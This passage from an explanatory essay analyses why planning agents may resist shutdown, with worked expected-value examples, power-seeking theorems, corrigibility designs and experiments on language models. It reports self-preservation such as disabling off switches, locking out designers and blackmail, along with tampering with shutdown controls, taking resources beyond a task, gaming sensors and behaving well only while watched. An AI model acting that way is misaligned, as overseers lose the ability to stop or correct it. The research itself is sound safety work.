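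But reducing a world model's average error doesn't guarantee better plans. One of Wang's world models had half the prediction error of another and planned no better, and Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to which plans succeeded. Developers need to measure errors on the plans that the search selects. Even a world model that is accurate on those plans doesn't correct a flawed cost function. If a robot's cost function favors throwing eight dishes away over loading the dishwasher, the robot may still load it because it wrongly predicts that the dishes won't fit in the bin. Correcting that prediction would lead the robot to throw them away.

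## When a planner has reason to avoid shutdown

A more accurate world model also predicts more of what could interrupt a plan, including a person about to switch the system off. That prediction led the dish robot to block the kitchen door. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with a simpler example in his 2019 exchange with LeCun and Bengio.

### The coffee robot

In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can prevent that. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said that the optimal solution includes preventing the shutdown, however small the chance of it, even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct. In his version the robot disables the person, but the calculation is the same if it disables its own off switch.

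Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the chance that somebody switches the robot off first is 0.01, and disabling the switch uses time and battery worth 0.001.

| Choice | Chance of coffee | Cost of the act | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Disabling the switch is better by 0.009, so a planner does it. In general it does so whenever

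p × V > c

where p is the chance of shutdown, V is what the robot would lose by it and c is the cost of preventing it. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if prevention is free. At a cost of 0.001, the robot leaves the switch alone once the chance of shutdown falls below 0.001. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side, objected that attacking people is risky for a robot. In the formula, that risk raises c, which can reverse the result in a particular case but doesn't remove the incentive.

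LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. In a planner, the strength of this subgoal is p × V, or 0.01 here, a hundredth of the value of the coffee. But if the robot sees somebody reaching for the switch, p is close to 1, and staying on is worth nearly as much as the coffee itself. The subgoal is strongest just when people want the switch to work. (Tests of existing systems are a separate matter, although *ShutdownMod* (2026) includes giving priority to the task among the reasons that language-model agents stated for not stopping.)

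LeCun made three technical replies to Russell. He said the robot's drive to avoid shutdown disappears once it has delivered the coffee, that designers would include safeguard terms in the objective, and that they could add more terms after unforeseen bad behaviour.

### When the task ends

After the delivery V is zero, so LeCun is right that the robot then has no reason to avoid shutdown, provided it knows it has finished. If it is only 99.8 per cent sure that the cup arrived, staying on to check can be worth up to 0.002, twice the penalty for disabling the switch. People are also most likely to want to stop a robot while it is still working, when its incentive to avoid shutdown depends on how long the work takes.

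Let the risk of shutdown be h at each step. Over T steps, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − h)^T

The table shows how much value the robot stands to lose when h = 0.0001, first for an errand that ends in a single cup, then for a job that produces a cup at every step.

| Steps | One cup at the end | One cup at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
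| 1,000 | 0.095 | 48 |

With ten steps and one cup, the stake is just below the 0.001 penalty for disabling the switch, so the robot leaves it alone. With 1,000 steps, the stake is about 95 times the penalty. The stake grows much faster in the last column, because a longer job has more chances of interruption and each interruption also makes the robot miss all the later cups. LeCun's reply therefore works best for short errands with a clear end and worst for an assistant that runs all year.

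Designers can limit how far ahead an agent plans, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name this as one way to reduce the danger. But it also makes the agent less useful. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it cares only about facts, it will then also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101 tomorrow. Thornley proves that, under a few conditions on an agent's preferences, more patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown, or to cause one if they prefer that.

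A critic can make a planner act on distant outcomes even when it looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose a planner looks ten steps ahead on the 1,000-step errand. Without a critic, the coffee lies beyond its horizon, so it has no reason to disable the switch or even to set out for the kitchen. With an accurate critic, it can also estimate the value of the state ten steps away. The chance of eventually getting the coffee is 0.905 if the switch works and 1 if it is disabled, but disabling it carries a penalty of 0.001. The planner therefore gains 0.094 by disabling the switch, just as it would if it looked 1,000 steps ahead.

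The planner has a long-range incentive to avoid shutdown only if its critic has learned that a working off switch lowers the value of a state. LeCun's critic learns from recorded intrinsic costs, but a robot that is off records none, so its designers have to decide what to enter instead. If they discard runs that end in shutdown, the critic learns nothing about shutdown and the incentive disappears. If they enter a cost for failing to fetch the coffee, the incentive returns.

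If designers assign zero cost to being off, a system that minimizes costs will try to be off. The dish robot would score 0 by switching itself off at once, compared with 12 for loading the dishes. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The agent therefore shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but does no work.

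### Penalties for avoiding shutdown

Designers can remove the incentive in Russell's example by adding a safeguard term that penalizes disabling the switch by more than 0.009. LeCun compared a machine without such terms to a car without brakes and asked why anybody would build one.

But the penalty applies to only one act. If locking the door lowers the robot's score by 0.002 and also keeps the person away, the robot gets 0.998, so it locks the door. Any unlisted way of preventing the shutdown is better for the robot than leaving things alone if it lowers the score by less than 0.01. According to Thornley, more capable agents could prevent shutdown by hiding behaviour that people would object to, arguing misleadingly against pressing the button, making threats, building a decoy button, or creating copies of themselves that ignore the real one.

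Thornley doubts that developers could train an aversion to every way of interfering with shutdown. The aversion might be too narrow or too weak, and nobody could tell in advance. Weakness is less of a concern in LeCun's design, because designers can read the size of the penalty. They still have to scale it to the value of the task, since a penalty of 0.009 would make no difference on an errand worth 1,000. With a hard constraint, they wouldn't have to choose a penalty, but they would still have to define interfering with shutdown, and Thornley sees no simple formula for that. For example, a rule that people must always be able to reach the switch wouldn't stop the robot from talking them out of using it.

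Designers could instead penalize the effect, subtracting from a plan's score λ times the amount by which it lowers the chance of shutdown. Eliminating the 0.01 chance of shutdown would then add 0.01 × V to the score and subtract 0.01 × λ. If λ = V, these cancel, so no route to avoiding shutdown raises the score, including routes that nobody listed. This method also tolerates some errors in the world model. If the model fails to predict that an act prevents shutdown, the penalty doesn't apply, but the act's score also doesn't rise for preventing shutdown.

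Good work also lowers the chance of shutdown. People are less likely to switch off a robot that doesn't spill coffee on them, so the penalty makes careful carrying less attractive. To exempt careful carrying, designers would have to separate acceptable ways of influencing a person's decision from unacceptable ones, which requires the definition they were trying to avoid. LeCun's reply therefore works well for a coffee robot with only a few ways to interfere, but is much weaker for a system that can talk to people and write software.

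### Does it hold for most goals?

The coffee robot shows that one objective gives a planner reason to avoid shutdown, but Bengio's argument needs this to hold for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether the concern comes only from treating machines like people, as LeCun and Zador had suggested, and traced it instead to the structure of the environment.

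Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so an optimal robot stays on in the other 18. With 999 other states instead of three, it would stay on in 99.9 per cent of the possible assignments.

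The theorem generalizes this count. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent can obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

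The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" means that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good rewards, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

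*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes two later proofs that relax some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objective can vary across a family of goals. LeCun's planners seem to fit that description because they pursue whatever goal picture a person supplies, so the flexibility that makes them steerable also makes the theorem more likely to apply to them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued formally that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

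Two philosophers dispute how much follows from such proofs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random goals but lets an agent care about how an outcome comes about, including its own choices. In a single decision between two options, such as shutting down or carrying on, random goals favour each equally often. With longer sequences of decisions, Gallow finds a bias toward options that allow more choices later, but this isn't the same as a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With up to ten rounds there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option at once, so if all the plans are equally likely, the agent will probably pull the trigger.

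Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the argument from counting final states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If the robot above had nine such states in place of one, nine of its twelve final states would be in Dreamland, and three quarters of the rearrangements would send it there. Designers could then make agents harmless by adding such states. If that seems absurd, because any sensible agent would value all those states alike, then counting states doesn't show much about shutdown either. Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how that agent will behave. He gives the example that he wouldn't rob an old lady crossing the street, and that the number of other crimes he could commit against her doesn't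 make him more likely to commit one.

These are good objections to predicting an unknown agent's behaviour by counting its possible goals. They don't apply to the coffee robot, whose reason to disable the switch comes from one known objective and a few probabilities. A developer can compare p × V with c to check whether a particular planner has such a reason.

Thorstad has good reason to distinguish seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. Likewise, the coffee robot's gain of 0.009 justifies disabling a switch but very little else. He adds that language models already understand such limits. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is less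 reassuring for LeCun's planner than for language models, because a planner takes into account only what is in its cost function.

### Correcting the cost and covering the camera

LeCun's remaining reply is that designers can add terms to the objective later. In 2019 he argued that machines will be much easier to correct than people or companies because engineers can modify their objectives directly. That is true of today's planners, which don't predict visits from their engineers, but it becomes less certain once a planner's world model can predict them.

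Suppose the dish robot still has its first cost function, under which throwing the dishes away costs 2 and loading the dishwasher costs 12. Its horizon covers the next ten evenings, and it predicts that after the first evening the designers will add the penalty for dishes in the bin. From then on it would load the dishwasher. The planner scores those later evenings with the cost function it has now:

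- If it accepts the correction, the total is 2 + 9 × 12 = 110.
- If it spends a minute locking the designers out, the total is 1 + 10 × 2 = 21.
- If the designers will step in only after seeing dishes in the bin, and they watch only the first evening, it can load the dishwasher that evening and throw the dishes away on the other nine. The total is 12 + 9 × 2 = 30.

A planner that evaluates future outcomes with its current cost function has no reason to favour a change to that function. In the last case, it even has a reason to behave well while it is observed. Both results require a world model that predicts how the correction would change the robot's later behaviour. A planner would accept the correction if it ignored such changes or if its planning horizon ended with the current evening.

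An agent with random goals may also have reason to avoid shutdown. Gallow describes an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires and certainly choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves it with only a third. If the values of the three outcomes are independent random numbers from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible of the subgoals that earlier writers had proposed, and he notes that such an agent may resist a shutdown intended to change its desires.

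*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't change the planner's calculation, which uses one cost function for all ten evenings and comes to 21 for one plan and 110 for the other.

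A planner can also lower its cost by interfering with its sensors. If the dish robot counts dishes through its camera, it can spend a minute covering the lens. It then sees no dishes, and its cost is 1 instead of 12. Thorstad mentions a simple simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

A better state representation can prevent this. If the world model keeps track of dishes that the camera can't see, the predicted state still contains eight of them, and covering the lens has a cost of 81. Planners that compare embeddings with a goal picture have less protection. Holding a photograph of a clean table in front of the camera could match the goal as well as cleaning the table would. The robot-arm planners described earlier wouldn't find this plan, because nothing in their training data resembles it, but a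 planner with broader knowledge might.

Bengio and colleagues go further and state, citing a 2022 proof by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, that the best way to maximize reward, where feasible, is to take control of the reward mechanism and then stay in operation. This also weakens LeCun's point that the drive to avoid shutdown ends with the task. Unlike a robot that finishes by delivering coffee, a robot that gets its reward from a photograph in front of its camera has to keep people from removing the photograph until its planning horizon ends.

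That result is about agents that maximize the reward signal itself. LeCun's planner applies its present cost function to predicted states, so it has no reason to rewrite the cost module. If it considers setting all future costs to zero and leaving the dishes on the table, its present cost function still counts 80 points for the dishes. LeCun's immutable intrinsic cost therefore mainly prevents changes that don't come from the planner, such as gradual drift through learning or interference by an intruder. It doesn't protect the sensors that feed the cost module.

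Immutability also makes the intrinsic cost harder to correct. Designers can add terms to it later only by replacing the system with a new version, which works only if the old system lets people switch it off.

### Designs that leave the switch alone

Several researchers have tried to design agents that do useful work without resisting shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, in which designers compensate the agent for the utility it loses by being switched off. If the coffee robot receives a utility of 1 when somebody switches it off, leaving the switch alone yields 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, compared with 0.999 for disabling it, so the robot no longer has an incentive to disable the switch.

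But the compensation has to be accurate. If a critic's estimate for the lost coffee is 0.8, leaving the switch alone yields only 0.998, and the robot disables it. If the estimate is 1.05, the robot does better by switching itself off. Even with perfect compensation, the robot places no value on a working switch, so it would remove the switch if being lighter saved 0.0001 in battery. Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to remain open to shutdown.

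Thornley has pursued another approach, in which an agent has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It prefers more coffee to less when shutdown comes at a given time, but has no preference about when shutdown comes. For the coffee robot, this means comparing the two choices within each row:

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody switches the robot off early | 0 | −0.001 |
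| Nobody does | 1 | 0.999 |

Disabling the switch is worse in both rows. It was attractive before only because it made the second row more likely, and that effect no longer counts.

An ordinary cost function can't express such preferences, because it gives every outcome a number and so ranks outcomes of different lengths against each other. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent ranks all outcomes consistently, and always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, it can be neutral between the two runs in at most six pairs. In each of the other 30, it has a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

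In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained small agents toward neutrality in gridworlds, simulated boards where the agents collected coins and could press buttons to postpone shutdown. The agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality. But neutrality here means choosing each possible run length equally often, so a perfectly neutral agent with two options postpones shutdown half the time when doing so has no downside. Like Armstrong's agent, it would also remove a switch if that saved some battery. And a neutral robot has no reason to avoid busy roads if being run over by a truck counts as just another early end to its run.

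*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. Suppose its plan is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 if they know which case it is and stop only the bad plan. The switch is valuable to the robot because the person's decision whether to use it carries information about the objective.

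That value shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.98. Letting the person decide is worth 0.99 if they never make mistakes, but only 0.97 if they choose wrongly 2 per cent of the time, and in that case the robot bypasses them. It will also bypass them if it is certain of the wrong objective, because it then treats every attempt to stop it as a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the design only works if the robot is already trying to maximize what the person wants, and nobody knows how to ensure that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even a robot with the right aim can resist shutdown when it has information the person lacks. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost doesn't contain the uncertainty this design needs, so he would have to replace it with a range of possible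 costs that the planner narrows down by observing people.

Other designs give shutdown absolute priority over the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the robot's uncertainty with a shutdown instruction whose value doesn't depend on the task and always outweighs the task's value. Designers then don't have to set a large enough penalty. But with absolute priority, even a tiny difference in the chance of obeying shutdown decides between two plans. A robot that is slightly more likely to hear the command while standing still would never fetch the coffee, unless designers tell it which differences to ignore.

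*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) instead proposes giving the AI the goal of being shut down. The designers put the AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with the shutdown button outside it. An AI capable of breaking out would do so and press the button, which would stop it and warn the designers. The paper sketches a proof that this prevents more dangerous systems, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability when they build the sandbox, and abilities must not jump so far between versions that the first AI to escape is already too dangerous. The AI must actually pursue the goal of pressing the button, and people must not build a stronger AI after one has pressed it.

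## Experiments on shutdown and power-seeking in trained agents

Researchers have tested shutdown behaviour in small agents that learn by trial and error on simulated boards, and in language models that use software tools. A limited literature search found no such experiment on a planner of LeCun's kind, only theory and proposed designs. The available results come from learned policies, so they apply to a planner only if whatever caused them would also operate in a search over predicted states.

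In one test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent walks down a narrow corridor to a goal, and an interruption may end its run on the way. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), which reused the test, the chance of an interruption is 50 per cent, and the agent can rule it out by first pressing a button. If an interrupted run earns nothing, reinforcement learning may teach the agent to press the button, depending on the learning rule. Q-learning rates an action by the best that could follow it, whatever the agent actually does next, and in this test it learns neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions.

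### An unfinished set of maths problems

The best-known shutdown test of language models comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

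The wording of the instructions strongly affected the rate of shutdown resistance. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67 per cent, and giving shutdown priority over everything else lowered it to 2 per cent.

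Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. He objects that this is a single study of a single task, that resisting did no significant harm, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. They had to ask for the next problem. The models also complied when the team told them a more capable system would replace them.

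These are good reasons not to infer a general drive to survive. But Grok 4 stands out only when the models are told to comply with a shutdown. Without that instruction, three models from two companies carried on about nine times in ten, and an operator who hasn't foreseen a conflict between the task and a shutdown won't have written it.

### Requests that a model can check

A model told to stop may also doubt that the order comes from anyone with authority. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a simulated Linux system and sometimes sent an alert telling them to abandon the task. The alert included a code that the models had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 still rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts, reasoning that an attacker could have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for a signed message, which the test could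 not provide.

*ShutdownMod* inserted a stop request into recordings of agents and programmers at work and measured whether the tested model stopped. The model could have the request's signature checked before it decided. Across 63,000 tests of seven models from 2026, between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of responses failed to comply, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column covers forged requests planted in files the model read, where stopping was a mistake.

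| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

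A model that ignores unsigned stop requests may do so only because it can't tell which are genuine. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the planted ones. Once it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared obedient, but almost anyone who could edit a file could stop it.

Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, so the developers had two other models rate how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation. The command-line tests scored 0.98 out of 1. Tests built from real programmers' conversations scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of ordinary use. Four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, complied every time in those more natural tests too, so their low rates probably don't depend on recognizing that they are being tested.

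### Why a model carries on

Four explanations compete, and each predicts that a different change to the experiment should affect the behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reasoning toward the task | Whether avoiding the stop, or breaking a rule, helps complete it |
| Imitation of human text | The role or story, even with no task at stake |
| Habits rewarded in training | The amount and kind of training |
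| Confusion about instructions | Stating which instruction ranks higher and who gave it |

In Bengio and colleagues' account of learned implicit agency, a model may pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating human writing, and training on human ratings may then strengthen them. They cite the maths-problem experiment among their evidence for self-preserving behaviour, but that experiment alone can't distinguish their explanation from the others.

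Confusion explains much of the non-compliance, as the effects of clearer instructions and signatures show. In the programmers' conversations, 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses that *ShutdownMod* classified by reason were slips, in which the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. However, 61 per cent of all non-compliant responses in those conversations came after the model had received confirmation that the signature was valid. Most of these could not have been slips, even if every slip came after confirmation.

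If a clear instruction stops a model from resisting shutdown, that doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning either. Telling a model that shutdown takes priority over the task changes its objective, much as a large enough penalty does for the coffee robot. A system that reasons correctly from the new objective will stop, but it might still resist in a situation the instruction doesn't cover.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested instrumental reasoning more directly by varying whether a shortcut was useful. They wanted to avoid dramatic stories, in which a model might just be playing a part. In an earlier experiment of that kind, Claude 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. Their seven tasks are ordinary computer work with an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid.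 In one, the agent has to finish an analysis before its machine is scheduled to shut down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits.

Ten models together took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5 per cent if it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness matters, because models that habitually used any control within reach would have kept taking the shortcut when it didn't help.

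Telling the models that success was critical had no effect, but this is weak evidence against instrumental reasoning. The value of a shortcut is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. With the official route open, models finished the task 98.9 per cent of the time. The shortcut could hardly increase their chances, so making success more important gave them little extra reason to take it.

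A threat to the model itself also had little effect on rule-breaking. In half of their runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would face termination if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. An automated judge flagged power-seeking, such as taking access or resources beyond what a task needed, in 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8 per cent), and human reviewers upheld 40 of those cases. The rate was 2 per cent in the baseline and 1 per cent with the threat alone. Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and it openly gave the 70 per cent threshold as its reason. A planner would do the same if repairing old work were the easiest way to avoid shutdown. The experiment therefore shows that these models rarely broke rules under this pressure, but not that they are indifferent to shutdown.

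### Evidence for imitation

Some behaviour is hard to explain as a means of completing a task. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor. They counted how often a model favoured keeping the current system when in that role but replacing it when in the successor's. Thirteen models did so in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

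More reasoning reduced the bias. It was 77 per cent in the ordinary version of one Qwen model and 33 per cent in the reasoning version, and it fell from 70 to 38 per cent when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length instead of briefly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models arrive at self-preservation by calculating its benefits. The scenarios contain no further task that staying in use would help with, so more reasoning would have revealed little benefit. The measure is also better evidence of role-playing than of resistance to shutdown, because a model that simply argues for whichever side it represents scores 100 per cent.

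Models in a University of California study acted to protect other models, although this normally doesn't help them with their own tasks. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be reproducing patterns in human data or might have a broader aversion to harming other agents. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) likewise attributes talk of self-preservation to the amount of human writing about survival. In its tests, longer prompts led ten of twelve models to produce more such talk. This supports imitation as an explanation of what models write, but the tests didn't measure whether the models would act to preserve themselves.

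### More training on outcomes

If reinforcement learning amplifies these tendencies, models should show more of them as training continues. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models answering questionnaires expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback.

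*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports a different result for training on checkable answers. The study tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen stages of training, each time with the same 76 prompts from the 2025 study *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. A second model judged whether the answers showed instrumental behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving people.

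| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A larger model from the same family also ended lower, going from 35.5 per cent before the later stages to 22.4 per cent after them. So training on outcomes doesn't always increase instrumental answers. The rise after preference training would fit Bengio's account, but with 76 prompts it could be chance. The peak is uncertain too, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at that stage, compared with 88 per cent for the final model.

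Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little direct reason to preserve itself or gather resources. Such rewards could still teach it to keep working until it has an answer, a habit that questions about hypothetical situations wouldn't reveal. *ShutdownMod* contains a hint of this habit. In 77 per cent of non-compliant responses in the tests without signatures, the agent continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. To separate habit from reasoning, researchers would have to repeat such behavioural tests on successive versions of one model.

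### What carries over to a planner

A planner's search doesn't pick up human drives by imitation, because training on human writing about survival would at most improve the planner's predictions of people. Drives or habits could still enter through a learned policy that proposes plans or a critic trained on human judgements, but designers can leave those parts out or test them separately.

Planners don't inherit the obedience of language models either. Language models usually stop when asked because training has taught them to follow instructions, while a planner takes a request into account only if its cost function includes it. Designers can instead have ordinary program code end the planning loop when a stop command arrives. This makes compliance easier to arrange than in a language model, but the planner could still prevent the command from being sent. *ShutdownMod* doesn't test for this,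 so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

The incentive to prevent shutdown does carry over if the planner's cost function leaves shutdown out and its world model predicts the interruption. This incentive requires no human text or training on outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes removing it by changing what the planner predicts. In the model used for planning, somebody can press the stop button, but the agent can keep acting afterwards. The coffee robot would then expect a value of 1 for leaving the switch alone and 0.999 for disabling it, so it would have no direct reason to interfere. But the robot would also plan as if nobody could ever stop it, so it might put a pan on a hot stove a minute before a scheduled shutdown.

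An experiment on a learned planner would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a world model on simulated runs in which a person sometimes switches the robot off, and give the planner a cost function with no term for shutdown. They could then vary the chance of an interruption, the planning horizon and the penalty for blocking the door. If the world model is accurate and the search is thorough, the robot should start blocking the door when the expected loss from shutdown exceeds that penalty. If it didn't, the researchers could check whether the world model had failed to predict the interruption or the search had missed the plan.

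## Whether explicit search is easier to inspect than a learned policy

If the planner in that experiment left the door alone, researchers could read its records to find out why. They could check whether any predicted state contained a person arriving, and whether any candidate plan included blocking the door. A learned policy would leave only its activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* bases much of its optimism about LeCun's design on this difference. In the comments below the post, its author argues that decoding a planner's predicted states might be hard, but much easier than inferring a policy network's aims from its activations.

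### What a planner records

For the office robot at the wet floor, a full log would contain the three plans, the squares each would cross, and their costs. An engineer could set the weight on the wet squares back to 0 and rerun the search to confirm that those squares decided the result. Planners with learned components produce the same kind of log, but some of it is hard to read.

| Part of the planner | What engineers can read | What may stay opaque |
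|---|---|---|
| Cost | Every written term and its weight | What a learned term or critic responds to |
| Candidate plans | Every action sequence and its score | Why the search never tried some other plan |
| Predicted states | The numbers in each embedding | What those numbers mean |
| Final choice | The winning margin, term by term | The practical difference behind the margin |
| Subgoals | The target passed to the lower level | What situation the target stands for |

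Engineers could, for instance, store every candidate plan that V-JEPA 2's robot planner tried. The log would show that the planner chose one plan because that plan's predicted embedding was closest to the goal's. That reason would be accurate, but engineers couldn't tell from it whether the cup would stay upright. One commenter on *Safety Implications* objected that such a system is still made of learned vectors, and that its cost function may not measure what people think it measures.

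A critic has the same problem. When the office robot waited at the wet floor, its log would have contained the critic's estimate, but no sign that the estimate was out of date. Engineers would at least know which module to examine, and could test it on a range of states to find where its estimates are wrong.

Subgoals may be the hardest part to read. In his 2022 paper, LeCun wants the system to learn its own high-level actions instead of using ones that engineers define. A plan for the trip to Paris might then be a list of vectors, with nothing labelled "taxi" or "airport". Subgoals also have a large effect on behaviour. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) found that two rounds of the cross-entropy method toward a subgoal beat thirty rounds toward the final goal on every task. Subgoals taken from recorded experience also had a higher average success rate than subgoals predicted by a network,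 although the predicted ones did better on a task called Cube (62.5 against 46.9 per cent). People can look at the recorded subgoals if the recordings include camera images, so using readable subgoals doesn't always reduce performance.

This assumes that each module does only what its label suggests. *Safety Implications* acknowledges that the world model or the configurator might learn a policy of its own if developers train the modules together. LeWAM combines proposing and predicting in one network, which makes it harder to test either function separately.

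### Copying the search into a network

Search is slow, so developers often train a network to reproduce its results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, made this method famous. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, follows the same approach:

1. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who is winning.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations. It spends more visits on moves that the policy favours or that lead to good positions.
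3. The program plays the most visited move and records each move's share of the visits.
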